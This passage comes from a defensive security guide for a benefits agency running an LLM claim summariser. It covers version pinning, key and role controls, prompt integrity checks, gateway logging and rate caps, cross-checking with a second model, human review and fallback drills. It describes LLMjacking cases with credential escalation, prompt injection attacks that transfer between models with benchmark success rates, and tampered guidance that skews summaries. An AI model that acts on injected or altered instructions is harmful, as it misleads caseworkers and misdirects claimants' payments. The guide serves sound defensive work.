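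Pinning the model version is still worth doing because it stops an honest supplier's routine upgrade from reaching claimants before the agency has tested it. It also makes a silent substitution harder to excuse, since the supplier accepted a request for one version and served another. But the supplier's filters and hidden instructions may still change while the version name stays the same.

An agency that stays on an old version also misses improvements. In the test that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. When the agency pins a version, it should therefore set a date for testing the next one.

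### Keys, roles and prompt records

Short-lived keys limit the harm from a leak, because a key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who later finds it in an old file. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, an identity specialist recommends using short-lived keys instead of permanent ones and giving each user access to only the models they need.

Temporary credentials don't help much against an intruder who can issue new ones. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to get round usage limits. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker started with a long-term key that could not reach the AI models, obtained temporary credentials,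 raised its permissions and used the administrative console to get access to the models. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed it down.

Separate roles are meant to prevent that kind of escalation. The program that summarises claims should only be able to send requests. One person should propose changes to the prompt and another should approve them, and neither should be able to issue keys. The separation fails if the software that enforces the roles has a flaw, or if a small team shares one administrator's login because the second approver is often away.

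Version control keeps every past version of the prompt and guidance, with the author and date of each change, so the agency can restore the version from before an intrusion. However, it does not record changes an intruder makes directly to the live copy, as CodeWall says it could have done at McKinsey. A separate program should therefore compare the live prompt and documents with the approved versions every few minutes, using an account that the summariser's administrators cannot alter.

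### Logging requests through a gateway

A gateway is a program that passes all the agency's requests to the supplier. It can hold the supplier's key, so that no caseworker's computer needs a copy. It can also record who sent each claim, which prompt and documents accompanied it, and what came back. With those records, the agency could identify every summary that used the altered page on earnings.

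The gateway can also cap usage. The agency handles 400 claims a day, so it could set a daily limit of 1,000 requests, which would have stopped almost all of the burst in CrowdStrike's case. If all keys share one limit, a thief could use it up overnight and leave caseworkers without summaries in the morning, so the agency should set a separate limit for each key. A cap also won't stop someone who uses a stolen key to make only 20 requests a day.

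A thief with the supplier's key can bypass the gateway unless the supplier accepts requests only from the gateway's address. The gateway may also have flaws. Help Net Security reports that in one of Mandiant's cases, an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. The logs are also worth stealing because they contain claimants' medical details. The agency should encrypt them and delete the full text once the appeal period ends.

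### A second model and human review

Comparing summaries with those of a second supplier's model, which could expose a backdoor, also helps with some of these attacks, but it is weak against a good prompt injection, which often works on both models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models. The attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Cruder attacks carried over less well, and none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

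Both models will also make the same mistake if they read the same altered guidance. The second model should therefore use a separately stored copy of the prompt and documents, managed by a different administrator. Using a second supplier lets another company see the claimants' data.

Human review can safeguard decisions that matter, but only if the reviewer reads the original file. A caseworker who checks only the summary will not notice what is missing from it. If the agency requires this review only before refusing a claim, it will miss the altered page on earnings, because that alteration causes overpayments. It should also review a random sample of approvals.

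Suppose caseworkers read 20 randomly chosen files in full each day. If the altered page affects 5% of claims, the 60 files read over three days have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected summary. A caseworker might still pass that summary as correct after consulting the same altered guidance, which is a reason to give caseworkers a printed or separately stored copy of the original.

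### Rehearsing a fallback

The agency may have to switch the summariser off because it has revoked a stolen key or found an edit it can't yet explain. The supplier may also suspend the account while it investigates. Caseworkers would then have to read each file in full. If that takes half an hour, 400 claims a day would take 200 hours, or 25 caseworkers doing nothing else. Most agencies could not find that many caseworkers at short notice, so the plan needs to set out which claims come first and which can wait.

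A second supplier's model can take over some of the work if the agency has already tested it on old claims and holds a separate account for it. Rehearsals are the only practical way to find out whether that account still works, whether the prompt suits the second model, and how many files staff can read in a day. The agency should restore the second model's prompt and guidance from copies made before the intrusion, or that model may leave out the same payslips.
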